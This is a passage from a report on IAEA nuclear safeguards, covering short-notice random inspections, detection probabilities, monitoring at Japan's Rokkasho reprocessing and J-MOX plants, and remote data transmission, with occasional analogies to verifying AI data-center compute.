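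The inspectors also found discrepancies between the mailbox, the stock list and the assemblies in the store. Some arose because the plant kept working during the inspection, and others came from data errors, software limitations or items that inspectors could not reach. Inspectors had to check source documents and question staff to explain them. Fishbone and colleagues did not report the number of discrepancies, so the trial gives no false alarm rate. It also gives no detection rate, because it tested whether the procedure was practical and did not include deliberately falsified items.

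### Use in Japan and Sweden

The discoveries in Iraq and North Korea led the IAEA to look for stronger safeguards at declared plants too, and it recommended short-notice random inspections (SNRI) for plants that make low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel. Osabe and Okamura's *Introduction of SNRI into an LEU Fabrication Plant* describes how the Japanese government and the operator Japan Nuclear Fuel worked with the IAEA to introduce them. They expected fewer interim inspections and better detection if the method worked ideally. Random inspections became routine at one Japanese fuel plant in January 1998, and the IAEA asked for them at all the others in 1999. One of those plants, which also converts uranium hexafluoride to fuel material, planned four months of rehearsals before starting.

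By 2017 the method had become typical for verifying uranium deliveries to such plants, according to an IAEA guide for plant designers. Operators normally report deliveries on the day they occur and hold the material for an agreed minimum time before using it.

*Safeguards Inspection Regime In Sweden* (Cedergren and Dufva, 2021) describes random inspections at Sweden's fuel plant with 48 hours' notice. Euratom initiates several a year and the IAEA at least one. The IAEA also makes one unannounced inspection a year at the country's spent fuel store, with two hours' notice. In 2019 the fuel plant, including its annual stock check, accounted for seven of Sweden's 38 inspections but 100 of the 180 person-days spent on them. The three inspections that Euratom carried out alone took six person-days each.

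### The chance of detecting a false item

Suppose a share c of a plant's yearly output is open to checking, the operator falsifies k items, and the checks are perfect. The chance that inspectors find at least one false item is:

detection = 1 − (1 − c)^k

Each false item escapes detection with probability 1 − c, and the operator succeeds only if all k escape. An assembly with 470 kg of uranium enriched to 4 percent contains about 19 kg of uranium-235, so four assemblies contain about 75 kg, one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. If 8 percent of the output is open to checking, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28 percent. At 20 percent, it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. An operator that knew all the inspection dates could reduce the chance of detection to zero.

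According to Boyer and colleagues, the IAEA's goal for low-enriched uranium is a 50 percent chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a year. If four assemblies were falsified, the IAEA would need about 16 percent coverage to meet that goal.

Coverage depends on the number of inspections and the holding time. Six inspections a year with a five-day hold cover 30 days of output, or about 8 percent of the year. A 12-day hold raises this to about 20 percent. If a check detects a false item only with probability d, c × d replaces c in the formula. The table shows the results for six inspections a year and four false assemblies.

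| Holding time (days) | Share of output open to checking | Detection with perfect checks | Detection if a check finds half of false items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 28% | 15% |
| 12 | 20% | 59% | 34% |
| 20 | 33% | 80% | 51% |
| 30 | 49% | 93% | 68% |

These figures assume that no two inspections cover the same days. If the dates were random, some would overlap, and a 30-day hold would cover about 40 percent of the year instead of 49. The IAEA could space the inspections out to avoid this, but then the operator would know after each one that another wasn't coming for a while.

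In the Columbia trial, the chance of detecting false declarations depended on the type of check. Inspectors checked the tags of about 24 assemblies at each of eight inspections. This covered roughly 19 percent of the 1,000 assemblies, which would give a 57 percent chance of finding at least one of four false ones. But a tag check cannot reveal an assembly with the right number and the wrong uranium. Inspectors measured only about five assemblies per visit, or 4 percent of the total over the eight visits, which would give about a 15 percent chance of detection. Longer holding times would have helped little unless inspectors had also measured more assemblies, because the same five measurements per visit would have been spread over a larger stock.

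The formula also assumes that the operator spreads its false items over the year. If it makes all four in the same week, they are on site together and leave together. At 20 percent coverage, inspectors who perfectly checked every item on hold would then detect them only 20 percent of the time, not 59 percent. A careful operator would choose this strategy, so the 16 percent coverage calculated above would not meet the IAEA's goal against such an operator.

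### More inspections or longer holds

At an enrichment plant, one cylinder of product can hold about 1.5 tonnes of uranium, which at 5 percent enrichment contains about 75 kg of uranium-235. The operator therefore needs to falsify only one cylinder (k = 1), and inspectors must be able to check more than half of the output to have a 50 percent chance of detection. Boyer and colleagues did calculations for four ways of achieving this at a plant with a capacity of one million separative work units a year.

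| Inspections a year | Holding time (days) | Length of each inspection (days) | Total inspection days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 5 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 | 3 | 30 |
| 14 | 14 | 3 | 42 |
| 18 | 11 | 2 | 36 |

The number of inspections multiplied by the holding time is 200 days or just under in each case. Boyer and colleagues thought operators would not tolerate the longest holding time and the IAEA would not want to make the largest number of inspections, so they recommended 10 to 14. At the time, inspectors made 12 scheduled visits a year for the same purpose, with a nominal holding time of 30 days.

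They also proposed using the mailbox to detect enrichment of undeclared uranium. The operator would enter each cylinder's number, the station where staff connected it, and when it was connected and disconnected. Inspectors arriving at random would look for cylinders that were not in the record. If the operator used 20 percent of the plant's capacity for undeclared enrichment, it would need about 19 days to make one significant quantity, and undeclared cylinders would be connected during that time. Thirteen random inspections a year would have a 50 percent chance of catching at least one of them. Cameras would watch the stations from the moment the inspectors announced themselves, so that staff could not disconnect a cylinder unnoticed before the inspectors reached it.

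The IAEA could use this method to replace scheduled visits rather than add to them. When Boyer and colleagues wrote, inspectors were visiting centrifuge plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year, including unannounced visits to cascade halls, and still had no way to detect undeclared production of low-enriched uranium.

### Warning, travel and delays at the gate

Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of slides about the IAEA, argues that the agency's inspections hardly come as a surprise. The standard safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to give at least 24 hours' notice of some routine inspections and a week's notice of the rest, but it also allows some routine inspections at random without notice. Notice is also less useful to an operator that has already made its mailbox entries. With 48 hours' warning, the operator could still replace a dummy with real fuel if the fuel was nearby, but it could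 not change what it had declared.

Travel arrangements can reveal an inspection in advance, through visa applications, bookings at the only hotel near a remote site, or requests for transport. A long journey does no harm by itself, because the IAEA can draw the date in secret weeks ahead. But if the operator learns of a visit two weeks ahead and the holding time is one week, it can make sure no false item is on site when inspectors arrive. States with an additional protocol have to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so they don't have to apply before each trip. A later paper on the Columbia trial, *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, reports that most of the inspectors came directly from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office.

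Plants can also delay inspectors at the gate for legitimate reasons. Under a version of a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule archived in 2013, a plant could not admit an IAEA inspector until the NRC had confirmed the inspector's credentials, and the plant had to telephone the NRC about them within an hour. Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* requires plants to let inspectors in within two hours of their arrival for an unannounced inspection. Two hours may be enough to disconnect a cylinder, which is why Boyer and colleagues wanted the cameras, but it is less useful for rebuilding a fuel assembly.

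### The cost of holding stock and the alternatives

Holding items takes up storage space and costs the operator money. The Columbia plant made about five or six assemblies a day, so each extra day of holding could add that many to its store. If an assembly is worth $1 million and the operator pays 5 percent interest (both illustrative figures), each day's delay costs about $140 per assembly. The loss of flexibility probably matters more. The plant's stock of 160 assemblies was about a month's production, but it still had to pack many of them within days. A strict hold would delay those urgent orders.

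An electronic mailbox that sends entries straight to the IAEA could reduce this burden. Inspectors could prepare their list before arriving, which would save some time at the plant. The IAEA could also send a message releasing items early if it had no inspection planned during their holding time. But the operator would then take the absence of a release as a warning that inspectors were coming. This would be similar to the notice Sweden's fuel plant receives, and the operator would still be bound by its entries.

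Resident inspectors would remove most of these problems because they would not have to travel and could check items every day. *Some Remarks Relating to Short Notice Random Inspection (SNRI)* (Murphey, Emeigh and Lessler, 1991) describes random inspections as a method for cases where the IAEA cannot have a resident inspector. One resident inspector would use 250 person-days a year, while eight three-day visits by two inspectors would use 48. The resident would also miss items made at night or on weekends unless the plant held them until the next working day. The IAEA has accepted the cost of a continuous presence at a few plants that handle plutonium in bulk.

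## The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan

The largest reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards is in Rokkasho, a village in northern Japan. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid and separates the plutonium and uranium from the waste so that utilities can reuse them. Inspectors can count fuel assemblies, but after the fuel dissolves, the plutonium flows through pipes and tanks behind thick concrete. The IAEA then has to calculate the amount of plutonium from volumes, densities and chemical samples.

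At full capacity, Rokkasho would process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1 percent of spent fuel is plutonium, so roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium would pass through the plant each year. That equals 1,000 significant quantities, or one about every nine hours. *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (Durst, Therios and colleagues, 2007) gives the IAEA's goal as detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a month. Several of the report's contributors had worked on the IAEA's Rokkasho project.

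### What the IAEA learned at Tokai

The IAEA's earlier experience came from much smaller plants. One of them, at Tokai in eastern Japan, began operating in 1978 and could process about 100 tonnes a year. According to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), the plant's builders had not made safeguards a priority, and the IAEA had little or no say in its design. In 1987 the IAEA started a 28-item improvement plan, which took about ten years to complete.

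Technicians found it nearly impossible to add data lines to the finished plant. The IAEA wanted equipment that could take samples with no inspector present, but concluded that installing it would be too intrusive and expensive. The agency still needed an inspector on each of three daily shifts whenever the plant ran, and more inspectors for the monthly stock checks.

The IAEA also recommended that the operator set the metal tubes left over from the fuel in cement, which would have made the traces of plutonium in them practically irretrievable and allowed safeguards on the tubes to end. The operator did not do so, and the tubes stayed under safeguards.

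But one retrofit worked well. The IAEA collected data from the tanks in the main process to follow the movement of solutions, an ability Ehinger and Johnson called invaluable. This monitoring later became the core of the system at Rokkasho.

### Planning from 1987

The IAEA began to plan for Rokkasho in 1987, six years before construction started. Many governments doubted that the agency could safeguard a plant of this size. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 experts from France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Commission and the IAEA met in a forum called LASCAR, short for Large Scale Reprocessing. The Japanese government paid much of the cost.

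LASCAR recommended that the operator supply design information early and that the IAEA draw up material balances more often, monitor the process with unattended instruments, and collect the data by computer. It advised using two independent kinds of containment and surveillance where material would be hard to measure again. It also proposed a laboratory at the plant to avoid shipping samples to Austria. It preferred that the IAEA own its instruments, but accepted that limited money and space might require the IAEA to use the operator's, provided that the IAEA could authenticate the data.

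The IAEA set up a project office in 1991. The agency received the preliminary design early, as LASCAR had advised, but could not yet say exactly what equipment it needed. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), also had contracts that made design changes very difficult. Early access to the design was therefore less useful than the IAEA had hoped. A data center inspectorate would also have to know its requirements before the operator signs construction contracts.

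Inspectors then spent about ten years checking that the builders followed the design. They could not check everything, so they set priorities and re-inspected a random selection of shielded rooms just before workers permanently closed them. For the most important tanks, they watched three complete calibrations, in which workers added measured amounts of liquid and recorded the instrument readings. A laser scanner developed for the project recorded the pipework in three dimensions, so inspectors could later check it for changes.

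### Following the fuel through the plant

Spent fuel arrives in casks at a storage pond, and cameras confirm that the casks leave empty. At peak, the plant could receive up to 1,000 assemblies in 90 days, according to Yokota and colleagues, who described the software that compares these arrivals with the declarations. Neutron and gamma detectors in the underwater canals show which way an assembly is moving, much like the bundle counters at CANDU reactors.

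Instruments that combine a camera with radiation detectors then look through the walls of the shielded cells and track each assembly to the shearing machine, which chops it into short pieces. The pieces fall into hot nitric acid, which dissolves the fuel and leaves the metal tubes behind. Neutron counters estimate how much plutonium remains in the tubes.

These counters mostly detect neutrons from curium, another element in spent fuel. To estimate the plutonium, analysts multiply the amount of curium by the ratio of plutonium to curium in the dissolved fuel. If the counters measure 0.1 grams of curium and the ratio is 200 to 1, the estimate is 20 grams of plutonium. If the real ratio in the undissolved remains were 300 to 1, that estimate would be 10 grams too low. Durst and colleagues questioned the assumption that the ratio is constant. The IAEA uses the same method for most of the plant's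 waste.

The dissolved fuel goes to a tank where the operator makes the first accurate measurement of its plutonium. Thin tubes reach down into the liquid, and air bubbles slowly out of them. The deeper and denser the liquid above the end of a tube, the higher the air pressure has to be. The system compares the pressures in tubes that end at different heights to find the liquid's density, then uses the density to calculate its level and, with the tank's calibration, its volume.

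The IAEA's solution monitoring system collects such readings from 92 vessels. The IAEA owns the pressure gauges on the 12 most strategic tanks and relies on the operator's instruments for the rest (Plenteda, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2014, *Hardware and Software Upgrade for the Solution Measurement and Monitor System*). Volume measurements on those 12 tanks reached an uncertainty of 0.05 percent during commissioning, which would equal a level error of 1.5 millimeters in a straight-sided tank filled to three meters.

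A tank's plutonium content depends on concentration as well as volume, so the inspectors also need samples. The operator's pneumatic tubes carry small sample containers from 23 sampling stations to the laboratories at 20 meters per second. The IAEA added its own light sensors, which record when a container passes and how long it takes. If a container takes two minutes to travel 400 meters instead of the expected 20 seconds, it may have gone somewhere else first.

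Chemical separation produces a plutonium solution, which the plant mixes with uranium and turns into an oxide powder that is about half plutonium. Neutron detectors on the enclosed workstations (glove boxes) estimate how much plutonium each one contains. Workers then put the filled canisters into an instrument that weighs them, photographs their labels, and measures their plutonium. Detectors and cameras track the canisters to a storage area, which the IAEA monitors with two independent systems.

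The plant turns its liquid waste into glass, and safeguards on the waste can end once the remaining plutonium is practically irretrievable. Detectors at this stage compare counts of slow and fast neutrons. Water slows neutrons down, so the comparison shows whether a canister contains glass or a solution from which somebody could still extract plutonium.

| Stage | Main safeguards equipment | Users |
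|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel receipt and ponds | 18 cameras, 8 neutron and 8 gamma detectors | IAEA, national authority |
| Shearing cells | 4 combined camera and radiation instruments, plus cameras inside the cells | IAEA, national authority |
| Leftover metal tubes | 6 neutron counters | IAEA, national authority, operator |
| 12 most important tanks | IAEA pressure gauges | IAEA, national authority |
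| 80 other vessels | The operator's sensors, with the signal split | IAEA, national authority, operator |
| Conversion to powder | 142 neutron detectors on glove boxes | IAEA, national authority, operator |
| Finished canisters | Neutron and gamma detectors, scale, camera | IAEA, national authority |
| Powder store | Cameras, neutron detectors, seal | IAEA, national authority |

The plant has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. Durst and colleagues put their output at about two gigabytes a day.

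### Why accounting alone cannot find 8 kilograms

This equipment supplements the plant's accounts, which cannot meet the IAEA's goal alone. The IAEA adds up the plutonium that entered, subtracts what left and what remains, and calls the difference material unaccounted for. Every measurement has some error, so the difference is rarely zero even when nobody has taken anything.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium in a year and the standard deviation of the balance is 1 percent of that, or 80 kg. If the IAEA investigated every difference above 132 kg, which is 1.65 standard deviations, an honest plant would have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A loss would have to be another 1.65 standard deviations larger to have a 95 percent chance of exceeding that limit. The smallest loss that the IAEA could reliably detect is therefore:

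detectable loss = 3.3 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg = 264 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. If someone took one, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 percent to about 6 percent. To detect a loss of 8 kg reliably, the standard deviation would have to fall to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of the flow. Even in the best tanks, the error in measuring volume alone is 0.05 percent, which is already too large, and any error in measuring the concentration adds to it.

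The IAEA can reduce the problem by drawing up balances more often, because less plutonium passes between them.

| Time between balances | Plutonium processed (kg) | Standard deviation at 1 percent (kg) | Detectable loss (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 | 80 | 264 | 33 |
| One month | 667 | 6.7 | 22 | 2.8 |
| Ten days | 219 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 0.9 |

A monthly balance would meet the timeliness goal but miss the quantity goal. Durst and colleagues describe the same difficulty and report that the IAEA responded by planning balances every seven to ten days.

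The table leaves out the plutonium still inside the plant, which staff must also measure at the start and end of each period. If the plant held 300 kg, and each measurement had an independent error of 1 percent, the smallest detectable loss over ten days would be about 16 kg, or two significant quantities. Some plutonium is in pipes, pumps and evaporators, where nobody can measure it directly. JNFL built scale models of its separation columns and evaporator to work out how much the real equipment holds.

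Frequent balances are also weak against slow theft. An operator that took 220 grams every ten days would have 8 kg in a year, while each balance would shift by only a tenth of a standard deviation. If the balances' errors were independent, some would cancel out when the balances were added together, and the detectable loss over the year would fall from 264 kg to about 44 kg. But a scale or tank that always reads slightly high causes the same error every time, and frequent measurement doesn't remove it.

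Small percentage errors would cause the same problem in a large data center. If an operator declared the work of 500,000 chips and an inspector could verify the total only to within 1 percent, the same formula gives a detectable discrepancy of 16,500 chips, which could be a substantial amount of undeclared compute.

### What the extra monitoring adds

Because the accounts could not detect a diversion of 8 kg of plutonium, the IAEA centered its approach on continuous process monitoring. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger 2010) describes the purpose of this monitoring as added assurance that the plant is operating as declared. A diversion would usually require someone to open a valve, empty a tank, or move a container in a way that differs from normal operation. The monitoring is meant to detect those actions rather than find missing plutonium in the yearly total.

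The software learns from reference patterns what normal filling and emptying look like, and raises an alarm when the readings differ. It also compares the tanks with one another. If one tank loses 1,000 liters and the next gains only 940, the amount of plutonium in the missing 60 liters depends on the concentration of the solution. At 2.5 grams per liter, as it might be early in the process, they would contain 150 grams, a small fraction of a significant quantity. At 250 grams per liter, which is possible after the solution has been concentrated, they would contain 15 kg, or nearly two significant quantities.

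This gives the IAEA good reason to doubt that a crude diversion has occurred, but not a probability of detection comparable to the one calculated above. A small change might stay within the software's tolerance. An operator could also invent a harmless reason, such as maintenance, for an unusual transfer, and an inspector would have to judge whether the explanation fits.

The operator supplies the readings for 80 of the 92 vessels, so it could try to falsify them. The IAEA checks those readings against its own 12 gauges, readings from neighboring vessels and random samples. At an earlier German plant, inspectors recorded the levels of 25 tanks from the operator's paper charts, and Ehinger and Johnson thought that falsifying many charts consistently by hand would have taken great effort. That protection is weaker today because an operator could use a simulation of its plant to generate consistent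 false readings, as a CANDU operator could. Independent gauges at the most important points limit what a simulation could hide.

Another weakness is that the sampling equipment can take samples from only a few vessels at once, so inspectors could not check enough of them when the operator declared its monthly stock. They instead planned to take fewer samples about every ten days, and the operator was to make its monthly declaration when most of the plutonium was in tanks that inspectors could verify. The system also needs its sampling schedule well in advance, which makes surprise samples difficult.

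The on-site laboratory speeds up results and saves the cost of shipping samples, but it makes the analysis depend on a single building. Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai (2023), in *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, write that shipping so many samples would be impractical. If the on-site laboratory became unavailable, JNFL would work with the IAEA and the national authority to analyze the samples in JNFL's own laboratory, even though they are used to check the company's declarations. The IAEA would have to authenticate both the samples and the procedures there.

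### The cost of sharing instruments

LASCAR had recommended joint use to save money and space, but it turned out to be difficult and expensive, mainly because most of the shared systems were originally designed with little or no authentication. The IAEA had to add authentication afterward, including protective cable conduit that would show tampering.

In one case, the IAEA abandoned a plan to share the operator's instrument for measuring plutonium in waste drums because it could not justify the cost of authenticating the instrument. Inspectors instead check randomly selected drums with their own gamma detector, which takes about 15 minutes per measurement.

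Authentication at Rokkasho has to protect the IAEA from both the operator and the national authority, because the two could cooperate to defeat a shared instrument if they knew how it worked.

Sharing also requires the IAEA to control when JNFL sees the data. If the IAEA measured 50.3 kg in a tank and JNFL saw that figure before making its declaration, JNFL could declare the same amount. IAEA policy is to withhold such data until it has received the declaration, so the operator sometimes cannot use readings from its own instruments when it needs them. The shared data network also made it harder for the IAEA to operate its equipment remotely, and technicians had to visit for tasks they could have done from a desk.

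Johnson and Ehinger concluded that the IAEA should own separate instruments where possible. Durst and colleagues, who included Ehinger, instead proposed that the IAEA relax its rules. Strict authentication would apply only to the most important instruments, and the IAEA would use the plant's many other sensors as supporting evidence.

The proposals can be combined, as the IAEA already does at Rokkasho. It pays for its own gauges on a few critical tanks and accepts shared signals elsewhere. An inspectorate at a data center could likewise install its own meters on the main power supply and use the operator's temperature and network logs only to look for contradictions. If it also had to authenticate every log, it might lose the savings.

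### A tank flaw, late software and too many pictures

The most expensive mistake that Ehinger and Johnson describe in detail involved the tank where the operator first measures dissolved fuel. JNFL had built an exact copy to study at a demonstration facility. But when it tested the real tank without radioactive material, the pressure readings were wrong because bubbles collected beneath the sheaths that held the air tubes steady during mixing. At the IAEA's request, JNFL cut the sheaths away, which took a lot of money and time.

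If nobody had found the fault before spent fuel entered the tank, workers would have had to repair it in a highly radioactive cell, and every later balance would have started from a doubtful number. The inspectors' involvement in commissioning helped both the operator and the IAEA here.

The IAEA was much too late in starting to design the software that combines the inspectors' data, so JNFL had to make expensive changes to the format of its declarations and the way it sent them. In 2007 Durst and colleagues reported that the automatic analysis of the tank data was still not fully working, so inspectors had to process much of the data by hand. According to Ehinger and Johnson, inspectors were routinely using the analysis software by 2009.

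Reviewing camera pictures also took more time than expected. Ehinger and Johnson wrote that it remained extensive work even with better software, and that in many places the IAEA had installed a camera where a more specialized automatic instrument might have worked. For example, if 70 cameras each took one picture a minute, which may be necessary where a canister can pass quickly, reviewing every picture for one second would take about 10,000 hours a year, or the work of five or six people.

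Durst and colleagues also said that the system for verifying arriving spent fuel by its radiation did not work optimally, and that laboratory results were still hard to get on time. They attributed this partly to how new the equipment was, since many systems were prototypes.

### Who paid, and how many inspectors it takes

The published accounts describe the safeguards as a large financial burden but give no total cost. Durst and colleagues valued the whole plant at about $20 billion in 2007. If the safeguards equipment had cost 1 percent of that, a share chosen only for illustration, the total would have been $200 million. For comparison, the IAEA paid just over €259 million for all the equipment its safeguards department had in service worldwide in mid-2025.

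The IAEA could not have paid for the safeguards at Rokkasho by itself. It shared the cost with the Japanese government and JNFL, while other governments contributed development work, equipment and experts for free. Ehinger and Johnson thought the operator should pay the largest share. JNFL also paid for items that would not appear in a safeguards budget, such as the replica tank and the scale models.

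According to Durst and colleagues, the approach requires inspectors on site at all times even with the equipment, which increased the IAEA's costs. One inspector on each of three daily shifts would take 1,095 person-days a year, as in the Darlington illustration, and several inspectors per shift would take more.

The instruments may still reduce the inspection effort per tonne of fuel. If both Japanese plants ran all year with one inspector per shift, Tokai would need about 11 person-days per tonne and Rokkasho about 1.4. These illustrative figures omit the technicians who maintain the equipment and the staff who analyze samples. Even so, a constant inspector presence seems easier to justify at one very large site than at many small ones, and the same would be true of data centers.

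Ehinger and Johnson wrote that trained, knowledgeable inspectors in the plant were the most valuable resource, despite all the instruments. The IAEA installed so much unattended equipment partly because Rokkasho is remote. Ehinger and Johnson thought a similar plant closer to Vienna might rely less on such equipment and more on inspectors.

### Still unfinished in late 2026

JNFL began building the plant in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997. It has postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). It began tests with spent fuel in 2006, but problems with the furnace that turns waste into glass interrupted the tests for about three and a half years. Japan tightened its safety rules after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the regulator's review has caused the more recent delays.

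The official deadline is the end of March 2027. In May 2026, the governor of Aomori, the prefecture that includes Rokkasho, said JNFL would definitely miss it, while the national government said the deadline had not changed. JNFL finished its explanations to the regulator in June, according to Saitama Shimbun's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026). In September, Japan's policy of reprocessing and reusing spent fuel still lacked a clear path forward because the plant had been postponed repeatedly, according to a Japan Times article reposted in nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

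Production would not start immediately after completion. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected the plant to recover no plutonium in the fiscal year ending in March 2027. JNFL planned to begin chopping fuel between October 2027 and March 2028, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025).

The monitoring system at Rokkasho has been designed, installed and tested, but it has not yet run through years of commercial operation at 800 tonnes a year. The false alarm rate at full output, the time needed to resolve discrepancies and the actual number of inspection days are still unknown. The equipment has also aged, and by 2014 Plenteda and colleagues were already describing new hardware and software to make monitoring of the 12 critical tanks more reliable.

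### J-MOX, the fuel plant next door

JNFL is building another plant at the same site, called J-MOX, which will make reactor fuel from the reprocessing plant's powder and has a planned capacity of 130 tonnes a year. *J-MOX Project*, a paper by Chew, Emmer and colleagues from the IAEA, the national authority and JNFL, describes a plan with more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras. Data will go to a central server, where software will check movements of material against the declarations almost as they happen.

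The IAEA started its J-MOX project in 2005, five years before construction. In early 2006 it set up a joint technical committee with the national authority and JNFL to apply lessons from Rokkasho. The committee has to approve each shared system's requirements, design and test results before work moves to the next stage. This should prevent a repeat of the problem at Rokkasho, where the IAEA discovered after installation that authentication was missing.

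J-MOX still uses shared instruments extensively, despite Johnson and Ehinger's advice. The IAEA, the national authority and JNFL each own and maintain some of them, but use standard parts and software so that the systems are compatible. For the operator's system that measures plutonium in glove boxes, the IAEA has been working out how to split the signals securely and authenticate its copy of the data. It asked the US laboratory developing the system to help reduce the cost.

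Communication has also improved. Since 2023, staff have held video meetings every two weeks. JNFL has also given the IAEA virtual tours of rooms before building them, so the parties can agree on where to put a detector while moving it still costs almost nothing. A Japanese expert who had worked on the project at JNFL joined the IAEA's team in January 2024.

The project has been delayed despite early planning. Construction began in October 2010 and was due to finish in 2012, but it stopped after the Fukushima accident. Work on the main building restarted only in September 2022. JNFL has since moved its completion target to the fiscal year ending in March 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants* (2024). The IAEA cannot install its equipment until the regulator has approved the relevant parts of the plant.

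The IAEA originally estimated costs for a 2012 start, so it had to recalculate the budget after more than a decade of inflation. Each further delay means paying the project staff for longer. Instruments that have already arrived need proper storage to protect them from heat, damp and other conditions that may damage them. Even in good storage, electronics age and software becomes outdated, so the IAEA may have to repair, upgrade or replace equipment before it is ever used.

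Chew and colleagues consider cameras a low risk, because the IAEA can send them to other plants and buy new ones later. A detector built to fit a particular glove box is harder to reuse. Standard equipment is safer to order early, while custom instruments have to wait until the construction schedule is reliable. But the building plans must include space, cables and power for both from the beginning, or the IAEA will face the problems it had at Tokai.

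## Remote data transmission and what it saves in inspector travel

Remote data transmission can replace some inspector visits at most plants, which get only a few a year, because inspectors no longer have to come just to collect recordings. It saves little travel at Rokkasho, which needs inspectors on site at all times. There is little evidence on how many days remote transmission saves, and the one statistical study of the question found more inspection days where its author had expected fewer.

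### From the instrument to Vienna

The data reach a reviewer in six steps.

1. The instrument takes a reading or a picture, adds the time, signs the result and keeps a copy in its own storage.
2. It encrypts the data.
3. A collection computer in a sealed cabinet gathers the data from several instruments and sends them over a landline, mobile network or satellite. Where possible, the IAEA now skips this computer and requests the data directly from cameras and sensors.
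4. A server in Vienna or at a regional office checks the signature and decrypts the data.
5. Software reads the state-of-health data, such as battery voltage or the time of the last picture, and alerts a technician if something looks wrong.
6. Review software lines up the pictures, radiation counts and seal records with the operator's declaration, and an inspector examines whatever does not match.

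Each signed message includes the time and a running number, so that someone who controls the line can't record last week's pictures and pass them off as today's. A signature alone would not prevent this, but a repeated message would carry an old number. Someone could still block the line, in which case the IAEA would see a gap but not know its cause.

Encryption hides what a message contains but not when the instrument sent it. If a camera transmitted only when a cask passed, anyone watching the line would learn when the plant moved fuel. Sending messages of the same size on a fixed schedule hides the timing. An AI company would have the same concern about a meter that reported only when a large training run started.

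The amount of data is small, and sending them takes far less effort than reviewing them. If, for illustration, a reading is 8 bytes and a picture is 100 kilobytes, a radiation counter that takes a reading every ten seconds produces about 70 kilobytes a day, and a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes produces about 14 megabytes. At that rate, all 1,359 of the IAEA's cameras would send about 20 gigabytes a day, which an ordinary office connection could carry.

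The IAEA has been automating its review of the data. In the year to June 2025 it authorized more than 20 additional facilities to be covered by a software package, developed with the European Commission, that combines data from different instruments. It is also developing an extension for Finland's spent fuel repository and two facilities in Japan that would check the data almost as they arrive.

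A network of links also gives attackers more ways in. The IAEA keeps its more sensitive information on systems with no connection to the internet. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists needs for which the agency seeks outside support, including the ability to quickly detect breaches of unattended systems.

### Growth since 1998

When the IAEA began routinely transmitting data remotely in 1998, it hoped to move some of the inspectors' work to headquarters and inspect less often. The number of links has grown steadily, but the IAEA has changed what it counts.

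| Year | Systems or data streams | Facilities | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 138 systems | – | – |
| 2010 | 258 systems | – | – |
| 2011 | 271 systems | 109 | 21 |
| 2018 | – | 137 | – |
| 2022 | More than 1,790 streams | – | 32 |
| 2024 | 1,927 streams | 167 | 32 |

One facility can have several systems and many data streams, so comparing 271 systems with 1,790 streams overstates the growth. The number of facilities with remote links is a better guide, and it rose by about half, from 109 in 2011 to 167 in 2024. Over the same period, the number of facilities with IAEA cameras fell from 252 to 231.

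Some safeguards now depend on remote transmission from the start. Safeguards at Ukraine's central spent fuel store, on the Chornobyl site, rely on unattended monitoring that sends its data remotely. The war stopped fuel transfers to the store in 2022, and three power plants resumed them in the year to June 2025. Without remote transmission, inspectors would probably have to travel to Ukraine more often during the war.

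### The IAEA's estimate for 2010

The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010. It had 258 remotely monitored systems that year, so each saved about one person-day on average. If facilities averaged two or three systems each, as in 2011, remote monitoring saved less than three person-days a year per facility.

The 277 days that the links saved in 2010 equal 2 percent of the 13,612 days the IAEA spent in the field in 2018. The workload was smaller in 2010. The IAEA's *Annual Report 2010* (2011) lists 172,180 significant quantities of nuclear material and 1,170 facilities and other locations, 19 and 11 percent fewer than in 2018. But even if the IAEA had spent only 10,000 person-days on inspections in 2010, the links would have saved less than 3 percent.

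The estimate also depends on a guess, which nobody can check, about how often inspectors would have visited without the links. If the saving per facility stayed the same, the links at 167 facilities in 2024 would have saved roughly 450 days, or about 3 percent of that year's days in the field.

### More data streams went with more inspection days

A 2024 regression study tested the IAEA's expectation against the agency's yearly figures from 1980 to 2022. Regression estimates how much an outcome, here person-days of inspection, changes with one factor while the others stay the same. The study included four factors that should increase the work: the amount of nuclear material, the number of facilities, the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the number of states with an additional protocol. It also included the year and three factors that should reduce the work: data streams,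 voluntary contributions from governments, and integrated safeguards.

Integrated safeguards are a reduced set of checks for states where the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. At power reactors, for example, the IAEA can check for diverted spent fuel once a year instead of every quarter.

The analysis used three main models. The first included all eight variables, the second had the best fit for its complexity, and the third kept only the variables with a clear statistical effect.

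| Change in person-days a year | All variables | Best fit | Clear effects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more data stream | About +2.5 | About +2.5 | Dropped |
| One more state under integrated safeguards | −176 | −178 | Fewer days |
| One more state with an additional protocol | More days | More days | More days |
| More voluntary contributions | No clear effect | No clear effect | Dropped |

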